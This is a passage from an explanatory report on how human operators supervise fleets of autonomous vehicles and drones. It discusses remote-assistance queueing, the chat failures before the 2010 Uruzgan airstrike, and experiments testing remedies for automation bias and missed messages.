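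Sharing agents across the fleet also reduces the delay caused by a given workload. In the earlier queueing example, one operator at 67% utilisation kept vehicles waiting for an average of 40 seconds. If 70 agents share a common queue, each request can go to any free agent. Even at 70% utilisation, fewer than 1% of requests would have to wait, provided that they arrive independently.

Requests for help don't always arrive independently, and average staffing figures are a poor guide to what happens when many arrive at once. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. If 700 cars requested help at the same moment, each of the 70 agents would have ten requests, and the last cars would wait four and a half minutes before an agent started on their requests.

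The Senate inquiry also asked about latency, the delay on the link between vehicle and agent. Latency varied widely between companies, and each company set its own threshold for when it becomes a safety risk. Response time also includes any wait for a free agent and the time the agent needs to understand the scene and decide. In Austin, a faster link would not have helped if the agent had a clear view of the scene and misjudged it.

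Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use agents overseas, and a substantial share of its agents had no US driving licence. The inquiry criticised this, but it is unclear whether it affects the quality of the agents' answers. The agent who made the mistake in Austin was in Michigan.

### Chat messages before the Uruzgan airstrike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, whom the commander of a US special forces team nearby had taken for insurgents. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). (Later accounts put the military's estimate of the deaths at 15 or 16.)

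A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for hours but did not fire. Several people operated this one drone, so the case can't show what happens when one person supervises several vehicles. It is relevant because the crew got much of its information by chat, and the military investigated what happened to that information.

Video analysts in Florida watched the drone's camera feed and typed reports into a chat room. The crew in Nevada read them, and the pilot radioed information to a controller with the special forces team. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* reports that the lead analyst had no direct contact with the captain who ordered the strike. Any warning from her had to pass through other people.

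Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the exchange from the investigation's records. At 5:36 a.m. the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew argued with these reports, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. He reported the children to the controller at 5:38, but as "two possible children". He later told investigators that the crew said "possible" when they were unsure of an analyst's report. A few minutes earlier, he had passed on a report of a possible rifle without argument.

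The lead analyst told investigators that she had changed "children" to "adolescents" in the reports after judging the children to be between 7 and 13 years old. She also reported that the vehicles had turned away from the American troops.

The military investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that drone personnel had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. "Downplayed" is more accurate, at least for the messages about children, because the crew noticed and understood them but passed on a weaker version. The pilot's complaint somewhat resembles distrust of an over-sensitive alarm, but the crew also expected to find insurgents and took even a stop for prayers as a sign of them.

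McHale also blamed the command posts that were supposed to analyse the crew's reports. One post had the drone's video on a giant screen, but its log has no entries for the two hours after 5:36. The officer in charge that night had been in the job for three weeks and usually monitored eight to ten operations at once. He told investigators that he had just monitored and seen what happened. His job resembled fleet supervision more than the Predator crew's did, although this was the main operation that night. The US Air Force (2010) also noted that the report found problems across ground units, operations centres and the drone crew.

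Much of the writing about the strike relies on a transcript of the crew's conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom of information request. Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, objects to treating it as a record of the whole operation. The transcript contains everything the crew said over their intercom and radio, but includes other people only when they spoke on the crew's radio channel. This makes the crew look more central than they were, though they seem surprised by the decision to strike. A second investigation, by Brigadier General Robert Otto, concluded that McHale had overstated the crew's role.

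Holder's main example is a reminder the camera operator gave the crew's intelligence coordinator about a minute before the attack: "Remember, Killchain!" Another member of the crew told investigators that crews type "kill chain" into the chat room during fast-moving situations to keep out messages irrelevant to the mission. Without that explanation, the remark can sound like eagerness to strike, because in military writing the kill chain is the process from finding a target to attacking it.

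On that explanation, the remark was meant to manage workload by reducing chat before a busy moment. Limiting chat this way can also keep out a useful message if its sender wrongly thinks it unimportant, though there is no evidence that this happened in Uruzgan. Holder describes the crew's conduct as often reprehensible, but he objects to using their words to explain a decision that involved dozens of other people, many of whom had more control over what happened to the vehicles.

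## What the remedies tested so far show about the causes

Trials of remedies also provide evidence about causes. If operators neglect messages because they trust planning software too much, they should read more messages after seeing the software fail. If they are too busy, seeing it fail should change little, but reducing their workload should help. The evidence is usually indirect, since a remedy can work for a reason its designers did not have in mind, or fail because the trial was too short or too small.

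### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tested failure training with a simulated spacecraft life-support system that ran by itself. When a part broke, a diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. As in Manzey's experiment on wrong diagnoses, participants had to open readings to check the aid, and each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds.

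In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report a trial with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure these students noticed. In the later test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth and the thirteenth.

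| | Warned only | Warned and shown failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm sounded | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first fault the aid overlooked | 80% | 18% |
| Students who missed the second | 22% | 18% |

The percentages appear to come from groups of only nine to eleven people, but the difference at the first overlooked fault is large and statistically significant. The trust account predicts this difference, because no alarm sounded and only someone still checking would have noticed the fault. The warning clearly did little by itself. The warned students then seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the training.

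The training did not make students less likely to act on a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had been opening only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent.

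People therefore seem to learn which function fails, rather than losing trust in the automation as a whole after one bad experience. This fits the distinction between compliance and reliance better than it fits a general account of trust. A convoy operator who had seen RoboLeader propose bad detours in training might check later detours against command's messages, but be no more watchful for hazards that RoboLeader didn't report.

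In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how long the benefit lasts. They had 88 students work with a similar aid for either 30 minutes or two hours, and the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 followed the final one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The published test gives p < .03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about .05.

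The early failure sharply lowered trust, which had not fully recovered after two hours. Participants who had seen the failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the other participants, and took no longer to open them.

This supports the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model in which a failure makes operators check more, but not the one in which each success makes them check less. Students were about as likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones (six students) as after 20 (five students). Those who had seen no failure trusted the aid more as the session went on but did not check it less. Two hours may be too short for checking to decline, and these students had trained for four hours and passed a test before they started.

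Failure training also does little to help people who look at information without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five turned out to have been barely aware of those readings, so opening more would not have helped them.

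### Warnings and instructions

Telling people about automation bias is much easier than staging failures. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but not before 2 December 2027. It will hardly apply to the vehicles discussed here, because the Act exempts military systems and leaves most rules for cars and aircraft to other laws.

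The evidence on whether awareness alone helps is mixed. In her comparison of individuals and pairs, Skitka also gave the 144 students one of three sets of instructions. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
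|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus a lesson on the two errors | 2.59 |

The lesson made a significant difference, unlike the order to verify or the word "Verify" added to each directive on the screen. But even the students who had received the lesson followed 43% of the wrong directives. They also missed as many unannounced events as everyone else, although they had been taught to keep monitoring when the aid was silent.

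One possible reason is that a directive prompts people to remember the lesson, and they have no such prompt when no directive appears. If so, a warning about automation bias might help an operator who is looking at a proposed detour but would do little for one who has not opened the chat window.

The abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Taken literally, this is consistent with Skitka's result and the Berlin experiments, because people in all of them kept making errors. But it is too pessimistic as practical advice, because both the lesson and the staged failures reduced some errors. Telling people to be careful has worked less well, and in Mosier's experiment with airline pilots, telling them that they would have to account for their performance also made no significant difference.

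### Explaining what the software is doing

Explanations might correct misplaced trust by showing operators when a recommendation is based on outdated or incomplete information. Naming the hazard that prompted each detour reduced errors in one of the Army convoy experiments and made no significant difference in the other.

In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested transparency, meaning how clearly an interface shows what an agent is doing, why, and the expected result. Participants sent different types of unmanned vehicles on missions, and an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. In three of the eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the agent lacked information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the interface showed more of the agent's reasoning, and their workload and response times did not rise.

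Trust rose as performance improved, which counts against the view that too much trust causes operators' failures to act on messages. The result fits better with the view that operators fail to connect a message from the commander with the plan assumption it contradicts. They can spot the contradiction more easily when they can see what the plan assumes.

More detailed explanations can still burden operators when several vehicles send them at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 90-second recordings of a search by four drones to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. In three of the recordings, two drones reacted to events at about the same time. One of these showed only a short label beside each drone, and 64% of the online workers who watched it followed both events.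 Another showed longer explanations in a box, and 48% followed both.

The researchers conclude that interfaces should explain only what the operator needs for an immediate decision. This advice is sensible, but the comparison only weakly supports it. Each worker watched only one of five recordings, and a gap of this size would not have been statistically significant even if all 78 workers had watched one of the two recordings being compared. Median workload ratings were also nearly the same, at 86 with the short labels and 84.5 with the longer explanations. If the detail had overloaded people, they would probably have rated their workload higher with the longer explanations.

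Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations worsen automation bias. In one recording a drone wrongly reported a person on the ground, and five of the seven experienced viewers believed the report. But every recording included some kind of explanation, so nobody knows how many would have believed it without one. Many online workers who saw this recording complained that they could hardly make out objects in the video, and most said they had looked at the video or wanted to. Some of them may have accepted the report because they could not see well enough to reject it.

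The same trial included a much simpler alert. When a drone needed someone to take over, its status changed to a request for human control and an icon blinked. Six of the seven experienced viewers noticed, although a second drone was changing its route at the time.

### Choosing when a message arrives

On the workload view, the same message should do less harm, and get a better response, if it arrives between two tasks instead of in the middle of one. Software could hold it until then. Let R be the extra time an operator loses by breaking off mid-task, w the average wait until the task ends, and L the useful work lost for each second the message is late. Holding the message pays if

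L × w < R

If tasks last 20 seconds and messages arrive at random moments, a message held until the current task ends waits 10 seconds on average. If interrupting the task adds 6 seconds of work, the software should hold any message for which each second of delay loses less than 0.6 seconds of work. That would include a routine fuel report but not an order to cease fire. The software therefore needs a rating of each message's importance before the operator reads it.

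In 2008, Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey tested software that held notifications until a natural break in office-style computer tasks. People reacted faster to the held notifications and found them less frustrating than those shown immediately. The participants were not supervising vehicles, and a late notification could not lead to the loss of one.

Experiments on task switching suggest why timing matters. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews studies in which people switched between tasks for an hour or more. Switching became slower and less accurate as people tired. In some studies, a cue or time to prepare reduced the loss of speed or accuracy from switching, but in one of these, preparing took more time than it saved. Warning an operator that a message is coming may therefore make the switch easier without making the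 reply come any sooner.

Another approach is to help operators resume their main task after an interruption. Stacey Scott, Farzan Sasangohar and Mary Cummings gave people acting as mission commander of a drone team an interactive timeline of recent events on a separate display. Those with the timeline recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately. Because the timeline did not reduce the number of interruptions or the amount of work, this is some of the better evidence that forgetting, or losing track of events while away from the main task, contributes to poor performance. The timeline did not directly help operators notice messages, though.

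### Taking over work when the operator falls behind

Adaptive automation does more of the work when an operator needs help and less when they don't, but it is hard to determine when they need it. Cummings and colleagues describe several possible triggers. The software can take on more work at a planned point, such as a bombing run after a quiet cruise, but this doesn't cover unexpected events or account for the large differences in how much operators can handle. It can use physiological signals, but these are noisy and vary greatly between people. It can also monitor the operator's performance.

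In 2009 Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested automation triggered by poor performance, using the same simulated reconnaissance missions in which they studied change blindness. One condition had no automation. In another, software always helped participants recognise targets. In the adaptive condition, the software helped only if the participant's detection of map changes had fallen below a threshold.

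Participants noticed more changes, had better situation awareness and reported less workload with either kind of help than without it. The help did not make the changes easier to see or alter participants' reasons for trusting the map. Taking away part of one task improved performance on another, as the workload view predicts.

Adaptive help improved change detection and reduced workload more than constant help did, which was less expected. If workload were the only cause, constant help should have done at least as well. Participants with constant help may have become less engaged because software was always handling the targets, which would mean that attention also plays a part. Help may also matter most just after someone has begun to fall behind.

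Hinss and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on interfaces that adapt to an operator's mental state over long periods of use. This gap matters because operators on a long, quiet watch may need an interface that gives them more to do rather than less. Cummings and colleagues mention switching automation off for part of each hour to keep operators alert.

### Telling operators where to look

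*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulated search in which software worked out which robot most needed attention and presented it to the operator. The operator had eight minutes to send robots into a maze, collect 22 objects and get every robot out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

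Operators needed advice. In a first experiment with 16 people, average scores were lower with eight robots than with six. Anyone given eight could have left two idle, but only three people held any back. Most sent too many into the maze and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

The researchers built a model of the team from that experiment's data and searched for the best order of priorities in each minute. The model predicted that operators who followed that order would score almost three points more. Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in each of three ways.

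| | Operator chooses | Software highlights a robot | Software chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the model's advice | about 50% | about 60% | over 95% |
| Time spent on each robot, compared with free choice | – | about 0.6 s longer | 1.6 s longer |

Average scores were slightly lower when the software chose, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The statistical test also seems to have treated each person's three missions as if they came from three different people, which usually makes a test less sensitive.

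Participants reported the lowest workload when the software chose a robot for them, but they then had to work out what was happening with it, which probably explains much of the extra time. So a remedy can reduce the workload people feel without improving results, because it shifts effort from choosing a task to understanding it. A system that automatically opened the most urgent chat message could have the same drawback.

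Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model should guide operators' attention and not dictate it, although guidance did not score significantly better than either alternative. One of their reasons is that eight of the 12 participants liked guidance best, and several said it had drawn their attention to robots they might have missed. The other is that the model was fragile, and an operator who is free to ignore its advice can compensate when the advice is wrong. A computer upgrade between the experiments made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15 and was enough to spoil the model's predictions.

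### Making alerts more informative

If operators discount alerts because most are false, an alert that shows how likely it is to be true should help them decide which to answer. The engine alert in the earlier example could give a "warning" when the reading is above the high threshold and only a "caution" when it is between the middle and high thresholds.

| Signal | Alerts per mission | Real problems among them | Share that are real |
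|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 | 8.0 | 53% |
| Caution | about 44 | 1.5 | 3% |

An operator who answers every warning at once and leaves the cautions for a quiet moment promptly handles eight of the ten problems, with only 15 interruptions. The operator can now tell strong evidence from weak, although the sensor itself is no better than before.

Experiments with such graded alerts have had mixed results. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and two colleagues had people do a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers, and found that graded alerts could help them divide their attention. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe tested alerts for conflicts with other aircraft on student pilots, and found three levels no better than two. If people discount alerts because they treat them all alike, the third level should have helped. Perhaps the pilots could already judge a conflict from the traffic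 display, or had no time to use the extra level.

Sound can also carry more information than a single beep. In 2009 Birsen Donmez, Mary Cummings and Hudson Graham had 39 military personnel supervise one or several simulated drones. Some heard a continuous sound that changed as a drone drifted off course, and others heard separate alerts. With the continuous sound, people reacted to course deviations 1.9 seconds (19%) faster, whether they supervised one drone or several.

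The sound also interfered with separate alerts about drones that would reach their targets late, and operators with several drones responded less well to late arrivals. The result shows that some of the delay came from the form of the alert. It doesn't show whether operators noticed the deviation sooner or believed it was real sooner, because a sound that follows the drone's course helps with both.

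An audible signal may have another advantage over a silent window on a long shift. Hinss and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became worse over time at deliberately directing their attention, but no worse at reacting to things that stood out. A tired operator may therefore stop checking the chat window well before they stop reacting to a sound, unless they have learned to ignore the sound after repeated alerts.

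### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Explanation tested | Result | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | Misplaced trust | Far fewer errors of the kind shown in training | No protection against other kinds |
| Lesson on automation bias | Misplaced trust | A third fewer wrong directives followed | No effect on unannounced events |
| Explaining recommendations | Misplaced trust, or failure to connect information | Better choices in some experiments | Long explanations may be hard to follow when events coincide |
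| Holding messages until a break | Workload | Faster reactions in office tasks | Urgent messages could wait too long |
| Timeline after an interruption | Workload and forgetting | Faster, more accurate recovery | No direct help in noticing messages |
| Help when change detection drops | Workload | More changes noticed, lower workload | Needs a reliable trigger |
| Software picks the next robot | Workload | Lower workload, no significant change in score | More time per robot, frustration |
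| Graded alerts | Discounting | Mixed | Weak alerts may go unanswered |
| Continuous sound | Discounting, or failure to notice | Reactions 19% faster | Interfered with other alerts |

None of these trials used real chat traffic. Some included simulated messages, but the experimenters had written them and knew which ones mattered. In a real operation, software that holds or grades messages would have to identify the important ones from abbreviations and half-finished exchanges in several chat rooms. Even people can disagree about this. Before the Uruzgan airstrike, the drone crew and the video analysts could not agree on how much weight to give a report of children.
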